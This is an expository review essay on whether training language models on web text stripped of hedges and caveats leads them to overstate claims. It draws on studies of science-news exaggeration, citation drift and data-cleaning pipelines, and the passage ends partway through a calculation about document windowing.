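# Whether pretraining on decontextualized fragments makes language models drop caveats and overstate claims

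## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. People on the web often repeat a claim without its author's qualifications, in a headline, a list of health tips or a forum answer. A decontextualized fragment is a piece of text separated from the surrounding text that qualified it. The hypothesis is that language models that learn from many such fragments come to assert more than the evidence allows.

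Suppose a small trial reports that "in 40 adults, drug X may lower blood pressure", and a website repeats this as "drug X lowers blood pressure". The website leaves out "may", which marked the effect as uncertain. This is certainty inflation, a rewrite that expresses more certainty than its source. The website also leaves out "in 40 adults", which showed how few people the evidence covered. This is overgeneralization, a claim stated for a wider population or range of conditions than the evidence covers. The shortened sentence may still be true. A textbook written after fifty large trials could justifiably use the same sentence, and a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell which source it came from.

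### Four links from source to output

The hypothesis is a causal chain, and it explains what models write only if each of these links holds:

1. Text loses qualifications as people repeat it. The trial's sentence passes through a press office, a newspaper and a few blogs, and copies of the bare version come to outnumber the original.
2. Data preparation preserves the loss or worsens it. Before training, developers collect, clean and filter raw text and remove duplicates, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls data collection and curation. A step that cuts pages into pieces could part a claim about drug X from the paragraph describing the 40 adults.
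3. Next-token training turns the loss into a tendency. In pretraining, the first training stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across the whole collection. The result is a base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe it as an approximation of the distribution of its training text. If nine in ten passages about drug X carry no hedge, a base model that matches them will omit the hedge about nine times in ten.
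4. The tendency survives post-training and appears in outputs. Post-training is the later training on instructions, preferences or rewards that turns a base model into an assistant.

No published experiment appears to test the whole hypothesis. Such a test would pretrain two models on collections that differ only in whether claims keep their qualifications, then compare how strongly the models assert things. The available evidence instead concerns individual steps of the hypothesis and comes mostly from studies of other questions.

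The main rival explanation is that post-training rewards confident answers, which teaches an assistant to sound sure whatever its pretraining text looked like. The hypothesis predicts that base models already overclaim, while the rival explanation predicts that overclaiming appears or grows once post-training begins. Both explanations can be partly right.

Confident falsehoods alone do not favour the hypothesis either, because a model can produce them without any hedge having been lost. Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting a model to text leads to errors even when the text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect a base model's error rate to be at least about the fraction of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of all birthdays wrong.

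### Hedges, boosters and caveats

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim, such as "may" or "suggests", and a booster is one that raises it, such as "clearly". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) traces the study of hedges to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that category membership is a matter of degree and that hedges make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. Lakoff's term therefore covered both kinds of word, but later writers mostly use "hedge" for the weakening kind.

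Hedges and boosters are epistemic markers, which are expressions of how sure a speaker is or how the speaker knows something. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) restricts the term to expressions of ambiguity, caution or indecisiveness. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also includes source attributions such as "according to". The wider sense is more useful here because a claim can lose its source as well as its "may".

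*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) sorts these markers in the most detail. Among weakening markers, it separates approximators, which blur the content ("about five points"), from plausibility shields, which lower the speaker's commitment ("I think drug X lowers blood pressure"). Its strengthening markers include boosters and factive verbs such as "know" and "realize". A factive verb presupposes that what follows is true, so "doctors realize that drug X lowers blood pressure" presents the effect as settled while seeming to be about doctors. Evidential markers, which name or hint at a source, can strengthen a claim ("a trial in *Nature* found") or weaken it ("I heard").

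A caveat is a statement that limits a claim's scope or strength, such as "in 40 adults" or "all participants were under 35". It often appears in a different sentence from the claim, sometimes several paragraphs later. Caveats are hard to search for because they need no special vocabulary. They are also easier to lose than hedges. Someone who copies the clause "drug X may lower blood pressure" keeps the hedge "may", which is part of the clause, but loses any caveats elsewhere in the paper.

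### Three failures behind one sentence

When a model writes "drug X lowers blood pressure", it can overstate the claim by three standards: how often such claims are right, the model's own confidence, and the content of a source text. Research on overconfident models uses all three, sometimes under the same name.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence, stated or computed, matches how often its answers are right. Of the claims to which it gives 60 percent confidence, 60 percent are true. Calibration is a property of many claims together, so one false sentence about drug X cannot show that a model is poorly calibrated. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, extended the idea from probabilities to words. A model has good linguistic calibration when the confidence its wording conveys matches how often its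 claims are right. BlenderBot, the early chatbot they tested, answered about 29 percent of a set of trivia questions in confident language, and only 14 percent of those confident answers were correct.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the definition to whole paragraphs by using a reader's forecasts. The reader sees the model's text and then assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these forecasts are calibrated, so that answers given a probability of 0.4 are correct 40 percent of the time. By this standard, an unhedged sentence about drug X does harm when it makes readers nearly certain of claims that are often false.

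A different comparison sets the wording against the model's own confidence and leaves the truth out of it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, estimate that confidence by asking the same question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers contradict the first. They then score how decisive the wording sounds, also from 0 to 1. For a response with a single claim,

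faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose a model says that drug X lowers blood pressure, but 9 of its 20 repeat answers contradict the claim. Its confidence is then 0.55. A flat assertion, with decisiveness 1, scores 0.55 for faithfulness, while a hedged one that readers take to mean "slightly more likely than not" scores close to 1. Hedging more than the model's confidence warrants also lowers the score.

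Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call agreement of this kind faithful calibration, and agreement with the facts factual calibration. They found that methods designed to improve factual calibration can make faithful calibration worse. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, combine the two. They define "epistemic calibration" as matching expressed confidence to actual correctness, and add that this requires matching expressed confidence to the model's internal probabilities. These two requirements agree only when the internal probabilities are accurate.

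Liu and Cohan tested whether language models use hedges in their own consistent way, for example with "perhaps" always standing for high confidence. For 13 models on 11 datasets, they computed the average internal confidence behind each marker of confidence. The averages were fairly stable within one kind of task but drifted across tasks, and different markers had similar averages. The models did seem to rank their markers consistently, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging at all. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 once unhedged sentences were left out. These results make it hard to defend the models' wording as a private but reliable code.

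The remaining failure can occur only when the model is working from a source text. If a model is asked to paraphrase the trial's sentence and returns the bare version, it has failed to preserve the source's certainty, even if drug X works and the model has good reason to be sure of it. Belem and colleagues treat this as separate from both factual accuracy and calibration. For each pair of texts, they subtract the certainty of the source from the certainty of the output. Zero means that the rewrite preserved the source's certainty, and a positive value means that it inflated it. They found that most of the models they tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

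The table below applies these standards to the same bare sentence in three situations, using invented figures. "Repeat answers" are the model's answers when someone asks it the question about drug X again.

| Situation | Confidence against accuracy | Wording against accuracy | Wording against confidence | Wording against source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question; 19 of 20 repeat answers agree, but claims held this firmly are right 60% of the time | Fails | Fails | Passes | No source |
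| Answers a question; 11 of 20 repeat answers agree, and claims held this firmly are right 55% of the time | Passes | Fails | Fails | No source |
| Paraphrases the trial's sentence; all 20 repeat answers agree, and claims held this firmly are nearly always right | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The paraphrase case also shows that the standards can conflict. If the model had kept "may", it would have reported the trial correctly but understated its own confidence. That is the right outcome for a paraphrase, because the user asked what the trial found.

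Lost qualifications in the training text could produce any of these failures by two routes. A model trained on the bare claim about drug X hundreds of times may become confident that it is true. Its unqualified wording then matches its confidence, and the fault appears as poor calibration. Or the model may learn unqualified phrasing as a general habit, and use it even for claims on which its own answers conflict or for source texts that plainly say "may". Evidence for one route is not necessarily evidence for the other. For example, a study of paraphrasing provides little evidence about whether a model holds false beliefs about drugs.

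### Why counting hedges is an imperfect measure

The simplest way to look for lost qualifications is to count hedge words before and after. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, checked how well such counts match the certainty readers perceive. Trained annotators rated the certainty of scientific findings from news stories and paper abstracts on a six-point scale. The number of hedges in a finding correlated only moderately with its rating (r = 0.55), so it accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in the ratings.

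Part of the gap comes from sentences that express doubt without a hedge word. Pei and Jurgens give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which contains no hedge from the standard list but leaves the causal claim open. Because of sentences like this, and because many findings contain no hedge at all, hedge words alone are a poor guide to certainty. When Pei and Jurgens trained a simple statistical model to predict certainty from the frequency of each hedge word, its predictions on held-out findings had essentially no correlation with the ratings (r = −0.02). The same kind of model reached 0.55 when it could use every word in the sentence, and SciBERT, a neural language model pretrained on scientific papers, reached 0.63.

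What a hedge applies to also matters. In their data, uncertainty about whether an effect exists lowered the overall rating sharply, while uncertainty about a number lowered it only a little. "In about 40 adults, drug X lowers blood pressure" and "Drug X may lower blood pressure" each have one hedge, as does the trial's own sentence, but the first drops the doubt about the drug and the second drops the caveat. Counting hedges would miss both changes. Overgeneralization needs a separate measure because even a good certainty score may miss dropped caveats. Annotators marked fewer than a tenth of the conditions attached to findings as uncertain, so a phrase like "in 40 adults" can be removed without making a sentence sound more certain.

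A hedge also doesn't convey a fixed level of confidence, so how much a reader's belief shifts when "may" disappears depends on the reader. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to give lower and upper bounds for the confidence that each of a set of phrases conveyed. The average gap between the bounds was 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as less certain than speakers of the other languages did.

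Counts are still easy to produce, and they may be good enough for comparing two large collections of the same kind of text, since many of their errors will affect both collections similarly. For single rewrites, researchers now show a person or a language model the source and its rewrite and ask which sounds more certain. However, in the validation study by Belem and colleagues, agreement among annotators making this choice was low (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The language model used as a judge in that study matched the annotators' average opinion better than a typical single annotator did.

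## How claims lose their qualifications before they reach a training set

The first step in the hypothesis concerns what happens to a particular claim when someone repeats it. This is separate from whether web text as a whole contains fewer hedges than scientific text, because a claim can lose its hedge even as the overall share of hedged sentences rises. Suppose the abstract of the drug X trial has ten sentences, two of them hedged, including "drug X may lower blood pressure". A ten-sentence newspaper story then says that drug X lowers blood pressure, and adds that regulators might approve it next year, that it could be expensive and that rival firms are probably developing similar drugs. The share of hedged sentences has risen from 20 to 30 percent, although the claim about blood pressure is no longer hedged. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires following the same claim from one text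 to the next.

### Hedge rates across genres

Two comparisons between genres give no evidence that popular writers hedge less than scientists. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, drew 100 sentences from research abstracts on genetically modified food and 100 from US newspaper articles on the same subject. Two annotators labelled each sentence as certain or uncertain. They agreed on 78 newspaper sentences, of which 28 percent were uncertain, and on 75 sentences from abstracts, of which 20 percent were uncertain. That difference is not statistically significant. In an older annotated collection, 23 percent of Wikipedia sentences were uncertain, against 17 percent of sentences from biology papers, which is a statistically significant difference.

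Definitions may account for some of the gap. The annotation rules treated vague sourcing as uncertainty, so they counted a Wikipedia sentence beginning "some people claim" and a reference to "some of Schumann's best choral writing". Neither phrase resembles the qualifications in a trial report. Estimates for scientific text also vary. Chen, Song and Heo (2017), in *Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words of Uncertainty*, cite an estimate that only 11 percent of sentences in biomedical abstracts were speculative.

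Earlier scholars also disagreed about whether popular science writing drops hedges. As Choi and colleagues recount, Fahnestock (1986) compared scientific reports with popular accounts of the same observations and found that the popular writers removed hedges, though the sample was small. Varttala (1999) found that hedging was typical of both popular and professional medical articles. Both findings can be right, because Fahnestock followed claims from one text to another, while Varttala compared bodies of text.

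### From journal article to news story

Health news offers the best evidence for comparing claims with their sources, because researchers can usually trace a story through a press release to a journal article. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They compared the releases and stories with each article, looking for more direct advice to readers, stronger causal claims from correlational research, and conclusions about people from studies of animals, cells or simulations.

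The researchers ranked causal claims on a seven-step scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks low, "might increase cancer risk" ranks higher, "can increase" higher still, and "increases" at the top. A news story counted as exaggerated if its title or first two sentences made a stronger claim than any in the journal article's abstract or discussion. By this test, 39 percent of news stories on correlational research overstated the causal claim. Among stories on non-human research, 47 percent inflated its relevance to people, often by omitting caveats such as "in mice".

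In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. Two researchers independently coded every set of texts. This time, 49 percent of news stories used stronger causal language than the journal article. The table gives the rates from both studies, split by whether the press release had already gone beyond the article.

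| Change from the journal article | Year of press release | Press releases with the change | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger causal claim | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger causal claim | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Non-human findings applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Non-human findings applied to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |
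| More direct advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| More direct advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |

In the 2011 data, roughly seven in ten overstated causal claims in the news followed a press release that had already overstated them. Universities also publish their press releases online, so each overstated one adds a copy of the stronger claim to the web, even if no newspaper picks it up.

The result for advice did not replicate, and it probably deserves little weight. Bratton and colleagues point out that their coding would count a warning not to overindulge in chocolate as exaggerated advice if a press officer added it to a release about a study linking chocolate to a lower risk of disease. Claims about people from animal research probably fell because many UK universities had signed an agreement to mention animal research openly in their media releases. Before that, press officers had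 a reason to leave the animals out, because mentioning them could draw attention to the laboratories.

These studies show an association, but the press officer and the journalist might each overstate a finding that is easy to read as causal. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). They aligned the main claims with the evidence in some releases, inserted explicit statements about causality in others, did both in a third group and left the rest unchanged. Bratton and colleagues describe the resulting pattern as similar to the one in the observational studies.

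Explicit caveats disappear even more often than careful verbs. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) added 534 press releases from journals, including the *Lancet* and *Nature*, to the university data. Only 14 percent of the press releases on correlational research contained a caveat about the causal claim, such as a statement that the study could not establish causation. When the press release had a caveat, 46 percent of the resulting news stories had one too, compared with 10 percent when it did not. Overall, 82 percent of the stories had no such caveat.

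Of the press releases with a causal caveat, 63 percent led to at least one news story, compared with 47 percent of those without. The caveats may not have caused the extra coverage, but the data give press officers little support for omitting them for fear of putting journalists off. Sumner and colleagues do warn that journalists might start to ignore caveats if they became common. Much of the loss of caveats happens before a journalist sees the claim, and brevity doesn't make it inevitable.

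Exaggerated claims would accumulate on the web faster if they also attracted more news coverage. The UK university studies found no significant difference in coverage between exaggerated and unexaggerated press releases. A Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite did find one, with exaggerated releases about 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

The rate of overstatement also changes over time. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared press releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015, before and after the original study appeared. It used a stricter test that counted only "can cause" and outright causal statements, because experiments had shown that readers do not consistently treat "might cause" as stronger than "associated with". Overstatement fell from 28 to 13 percent. Under the same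 test, the 2011 figure was 19 percent instead of the 33 percent in the table, so a good part of the original rate came from changes that readers may not notice.

Overstatement in news stories fell from 30 to 20 percent over the same period, but the drop was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues calculated that they should expect a drop of about this size, since some journalists overstate careful press releases and others tone down bold ones. They could not tell whether the original study had changed practice or 2014 had been a bad year.

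### When a claim grows but sounds less certain

The strongest evidence against the first link comes from Pei and Jurgens, who matched 6,586 findings in paper abstracts with the same findings in news articles. A model they trained rated the news versions as less certain on average, even after they controlled for factors such as field, journal and sentence length. Journalists often added words like "roughly" to exact figures and were cautious about recommendations that the scientists had stated firmly.

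The matching was fairly accurate, with 63 of 70 checked pairs referring to the same finding. However, the method for extracting findings from the news kept only sentences with a word such as "find" or "conclude". It could include "researchers found that drug X lowers blood pressure" but not "drug X lowers blood pressure", which is the sort of fragment the hypothesis is about.

The result also conflicts less with the press-release studies than it appears to, because the two measure different things. A journalist who turns "people taking drug X had lower blood pressure" into "drug X may lower blood pressure" has added a hedge but also turned a correlation into a possible cause. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example. A paper reported with confidence that fathers' conversations about weight were correlated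 with dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. In the retold version, parents' talk about weight could cause eating disorders in kids. The new wording is more tentative, but it extends the claim from fathers to parents and replaces a correlation with a possible cause.

Annotators with relevant degrees compared 800 findings in papers with versions in news articles and tweets. Certainty rose in 33 percent of the pairs and, since it changed in 60 percent, must have fallen in about 27 percent. Changes in scope were more one-sided. News versions were more general than the paper in 42.5 percent of pairs and more specific in 28.5 percent. For tweets, the figures were 67.4 and 16.5 percent.

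The difference between the two directions is more informative than either figure alone, because annotators often disagreed (agreement on generality was 0.20, where 0 is chance) and random disagreement produces apparent changes both ways. The researchers had also removed pairs with almost identical wording, which makes change look more common than it is. Comparing the two directions suggests that certainty barely changes on balance while claims become broader, especially in tweets, so the evidence for overgeneralization is stronger than the evidence for lost hedges.

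In the same study, Wührl and colleagues also used a classifier to compare about 72,000 pairs of papers and tweets, and found that the vast majority of tweets were more certain than the paper. But the classifier was only moderately accurate, and the human annotations showed no difference between tweets and news in how often certainty rose.

The result also depends on which part of the paper the news is compared with. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) extends the comparison to 1.1 million pairs, with findings from every section of the papers. News versions again tended to be weaker than the abstract, but they tended to be stronger than the paper's own wording when the finding came from a limitations section. Journalists may drop the cautions in those sections, or scientists may write more cautiously there than anywhere else.

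### Abstracts and full papers

If abstracts already overstate what the full papers support, a claim that matches an abstract's certainty may still be overstated. The difference between abstract and paper also matters for language models, because paywalls and copyright can leave developers with only the abstract to train on.

For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, full articles from eight journals, all published by MDPI. He asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, which covered subjects from agronomy to healthcare, the claim was weakest in the discussion. It was strongest sometimes in the abstract and sometimes in the conclusions. In the humanities and social science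 journals, its strength was similar throughout.

The study suggests that abstracts often state results more firmly than the full articles do. It does not show that training on abstracts makes a model overconfident, because the model that did the rating was given the whole article. Thelwall did not compare its ratings with human ones, reasoning that a model's reading was what mattered. Many articles also lacked a full set of scores and were excluded, leaving between 16 and 59 percent of each journal's sample.

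Some claims are already overstated in the original paper. Among the 168 articles on correlational research that Bratton and colleagues examined for 2014 and 2015, about 40 percent made causal claims in the abstract or discussion. A model trained on the full text of such an article could still learn the overstated claim. Scientists may also be hedging less than they used to. Thelwall cites a count of hedge words in 2,652 articles from the journal *Science*, which found that hedging declined between 1997 and 2021.

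Bratton and colleagues also cite a finding that later meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, failed to confirm around half of the correlations behind causal claims in the media.

### Hedges and context lost in citation

Scientists also alter one another's claims. Chen and colleagues write that scientists who paraphrase hedged statements "often omit the original hedges", and they cite a 2001 study that followed five hedged findings from the journal *Ecology* through 50 later citations. The citing authors kept a hedge in 32 and dropped it in 18. "Often" is defensible for 36 percent, but a reader who has only Chen and colleagues' summary could easily think that most citations drop the hedge, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

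The 2001 study found no increase in dropped hedges over two decades, although 50 citations are too few to rule one out. If new evidence were the main reason for these omissions, authors should have dropped more hedges as the years passed.

Omitting a caveat about where a finding applies can do more damage than dropping a "may". In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) describe how a short 1980 letter titled "Addiction rare in patients treated with narcotics" came to be cited. Its evidence concerned hospital inpatients, a restriction the title leaves out. By 2017, more than 600 publications had cited the letter, and fewer than a fifth of them acknowledged the hospital setting. Many used it to support prescribing opioids more widely, and the resulting belief that addiction was unlikely contributed to the opioid epidemic.

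It is an extreme case. To see what usually happens, the same researchers paired 13 million citing sentences with the closest matching claim in the cited paper and scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Most scores clustered around 3.5. They then looked for a "telephone effect", in which a claim drifts further from the original as it passes through other papers. In about 50,000 matched pairs of papers that cited the same claim, those that also cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower than those that cited only the original.

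That is a small difference on a scale from 1 to 5. The score also combines topic, generality and accuracy, so a low value could reflect an added hedge as easily as a missing one. Chen and colleagues also cite a closer reading of 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals, which better shows how often citations distort the original meaning. About 19 percent of those claims left out crucial nuances or completely misrepresented the earlier research.

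Repeated citation can also leave a claim's wording intact while losing track of its evidence. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two much-repeated figures, one about food and one about water, through the documents cited for them. For the food figure, 40 percent of the citation paths ended in a document that did not contain the claim, and about as many ended in one that made the claim without data or a further citation. For the water figure, each share was about 30 percent. One United Nations report was cited at least six times for a number that does not appear in it. Training on these documents would expose a model many times to what looks like a well-referenced fact, with nothing in the wording to suggest that the support was missing.

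### Copying on the web

Evidence on how wording changes once a claim is circulating online is thinner. *Multi-Level Modeling of Quotation Families Morphogenesis* (2012) examines how quotations vary as bloggers and news sites repeat them. Quotations of about eight words changed the most. The suggested explanation is that people tend to copy and paste long quotations and can reproduce very short ones from memory, but make mistakes when they try to remember those in between. These findings don't show that quotations get shorter as they spread, or that the words people lose are hedges.

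The study does raise the possibility that a version that is already common gets copied more often, so its lead over the alternatives may grow. An interviewee in *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), a study of how research on human–computer interaction reaches the public, described a similar pattern, in which 20 or 30 outlets would publish slight rewrites of a newswire story. Sometimes the first story presented a finding as a possibility and the follow-up coverage did not. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates why the rate at which individual writers drop qualifications can understate the effect on a collection of web text. If one outlet deletes "may" and twenty others copy that version, the unqualified claim appears 21 times and the hedged original once.

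## How training pipelines separate claims from their context

Developers usually change web pages before training on them. They extract the text from each page's code, filter it, remove duplicates, sometimes have a language model rewrite it, and then join the results and cut them into pieces of equal length. Suppose a page on a health site says that drug X lowers blood pressure. The claim appears under the heading "Early results", a table gives the size of the trial, and a sentence about 400 tokens away says that the trial enrolled only 40 adults. This processing can remove any of these qualifications but leave the claim.

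Most pipeline steps work on lines, tables or whole pages, so they rarely remove a word like "may" without also removing the clause around it. A caveat that sits elsewhere on the page is easier to lose, because a step can remove it and keep the claim. Developers usually judge a step by how much text it keeps and how well the resulting models score on benchmarks. No published study appears to have counted the caveats lost at any step, so the evidence is mostly about what each step could remove.

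### Extracting the text

Many large training sets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The raw pages are in HTML, which mixes the main text with menus, adverts and layout instructions. A program called an extractor tries to keep the main text and discard the rest. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three common extractors (resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText) and then applied the same filters to each output. Of the pages that remained in at least one filtered output, 61 percent remained in only one.

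The extractors also treated tables differently. In the pages that Li and colleagues inspected, jusText generally removed tables altogether, trafilatura sometimes lost the contents of cells, and resiliparse sometimes ran columns together. To test the effect, the researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on a mix that included many pages with tables. On a test of answering questions from tables, the models scored 11.9 percent with resiliparse, 3.7 percent with trafilatura and 1.6 percent with jusText. On standard language benchmarks, the models scored about the same with all three extractors. A developer who checked only those benchmarks could therefore discard nearly every table, including the one with the size of the drug X trial, without noticing.

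In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared extracted text with the annotated main content of 7,887 web pages. Their score rewards shared sequences of words and penalises both missing and surplus text. Trafilatura scored 64 percent, and their own extractor, which uses a small language model to classify each block of a page, scored 82 percent. The score doesn't show how much of trafilatura's shortfall was missing text and how much was surplus. Before classifying anything, the new extractor deletes the HTML elements for page headers and asides, on the grounds that they rarely hold main content. It would probably delete an editor's note in a side box warning that the drug X results are preliminary.

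Headings can limit a claim too, but C4, an influential early training set of web text, dropped nearly all of them. It kept only lines that ended in a terminal punctuation mark. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) points out that this rule discards headings because they don't end in full stops. The heading "Early results" would be removed, while the paragraph beneath it would remain. Later collections often kept more. According to the paper on DCLM, a newer web collection, its extractor retained about 10 percent more text than an alternative, including some section titles.

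C4 also provides the clearest documented case of a pipeline deleting a marker of doubt while keeping the claim it marked. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) reports that C4's rules removed "[citation needed]", the tag that Wikipedia editors attach to statements without a source. The rule was meant to remove clutter, and its effect on a model was probably small because such tags are rare in web text.

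### Filtering and removing duplicates

A filter that accepts or rejects whole pages keeps each page's claims and caveats together, but it changes the mix of pages. Some developers select pages for educational value. For its *DeepSeek-V4* models (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek put particular emphasis on long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports, which should bring in more caveats along with the claims they limit.

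Nobody appears to have compared hedge rates before and after quality filtering, and it is hard to guess whether filtering raises or lowers them. Filters that favour textbook-like pages may also favour unhedged statements. But the genre comparison described earlier found more sentences expressing uncertainty in Wikipedia than in biology papers, so a preference for reference works need not reduce hedging. Researchers do measure other features of style. *BeyondWeb* (2025) estimates that 3.67 percent of web data is conversational and reports that raising this share improves benchmark scores by up to 0.9 points.

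Zhou and colleagues came closest to counting hedges when they looked for epistemic markers in a popular pretraining dataset. On question-answering websites, markers of uncertainty were associated with answers and markers of certainty with questions. For example, a person asking for help might write "I'm sure I installed it correctly", and the person replying might write "I think the path is wrong". This is some evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which web text teaches models that answers come without hedges. But it doesn't show how many answers had no marker at all, and those answers are the most relevant to the hypothesis.

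Filters that work line by line can separate a claim from its caveat. Henriksson and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label 328,472 lines from FineWeb, a large, already cleaned collection of web text. After some manual correction, 14 percent of the lines counted as low quality, including references and citations (2.7 percent of all lines) and legal or administrative text (0.9 percent). Removing such lines would separate claims from their sources, and could also remove caveats such as "this page is not medical advice", which could easily pass for legal text.

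The researchers then trained a classifier to apply the labels to 15 million documents. Its stricter setting removed 25 percent of the data, whereas only 14 percent of lines had been labelled as low quality, so it must have discarded a good deal of text that the labelling would have kept. Small models trained on the filtered text reached the unfiltered model's best score on HellaSwag in about a third fewer steps. In that test, a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage, which it could do well without having seen any disclaimers in training.

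Removing text that matches fixed patterns can also separate claims from their context. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used this method to strip page numbers, licence statements and preambles from documents. A notice that a report is a draft or that its figures are provisional often appears in the preamble.

Removing duplicates partly counteracts the effect the hypothesis predicts. Developers commonly search for groups of nearly identical documents and keep one from each. In the earlier example of 21 unhedged copies to one hedged original, the ratio could fall to about 1 to 1 if the copies are similar enough to one another. This process misses looser rewrites of the story and short claims repeated inside otherwise different pages. If a hedged and an unhedged version differ by a single word, it may keep either one.

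Of all the cleaning steps, deduplication of individual lines seems most likely to remove caveats more often than the claims they qualify. A page's main claim is often worded uniquely, while its caveat may be a standard sentence that appears on thousands of pages, such as "These findings have not been peer reviewed". A program that deletes frequent lines would then delete the caveat and keep the claim. Meta used aggressive line-level deduplication for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it removed menus and cookie warnings but also "frequent high-quality text". Meta kept the step because it improved evaluation results. It is unknown how much of the lost text consisted of caveats.

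### Rewriting pages for training

Since about 2024, developers have also used language models to rephrase web pages and trained new models on the results. Rephrasing is the only stage of data preparation that can easily change a "may" into an "is". Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that the creators of one collection, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens. The prompts for that collection included requests for a condensed version of a page, a list of its key information, a passage in the style of a textbook, and questions and answers.

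Niklaus and colleagues compared these prompts with four of their own, which turn a page into a mathematics problem, a table, a list of frequently asked questions or a tutorial. For each prompt, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. A model trained on DCLM alone scored 13.8. Models trained with the four new formats scored between 14.3 and 15.3, those trained with condensed pages or lists of key information scored about 13, and the one trained with textbook-style passages scored 11.8.

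The study describes the successful formats as organising information into "discrete, logical, and queryable units", which is close to a definition of a decontextualized fragment. An entry in a list of frequently asked questions could still say that drug X lowered blood pressure in one trial of 40 adults, but the benchmarks would not reward including those details. The study also found no benefit from using models larger than about 1 billion parameters to do the rewriting, except with one complicated prompt. This gives developers a reason to use small, cheap models for the task, whether or not those models are good at preserving qualifications.

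Rephrasing prompts differ in how strictly they require a model to preserve the original text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes prompts that ask for clear, coherent and well-structured English like that of Wikipedia, which a model could try to achieve by removing a clumsy hedge. A much stricter prompt in *KItCAT* (2026), a study of how to add knowledge to models, requires the model to preserve all specific details, add and omit nothing, and name the source if the original does. Neither study tests whether the rewritten text kept its hedges.

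Most of the models Belem and colleagues tested tended to inflate certainty when rewriting, and this is the best reason for concern. If the same holds for the models and prompts that produce training data, rephrasing would inflate claims across a large share of a collection. Mixing in original pages limits the damage, and they still made up half of the tokens in the experiments above. A direct check would be fairly easy because Niklaus and colleagues have released their prompts and 486 billion tokens of rephrased text. Researchers could compare a sample with its sources using the paired certainty ratings described earlier.

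### Cutting documents into windows

Models train on sequences of a fixed length L, called windows. The traditional method joins all the documents end to end, with a special token marking where each one stops, and cuts the result every L tokens. The model processes each window separately, so if a cut falls between the claim about drug X and the sentence about 40 adults, it never processes the two together.

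The chance of this is easy to work out. Suppose the caveat is d tokens from the claim, with d no larger than L. There are d places between them where a cut could fall. Cuts come every L tokens, and a document's starting point is effectively random relative to them, so each place has a probability of 1/L of being a cut. Two cuts can't both fall within a stretch that short, so the probabilities simply add up:

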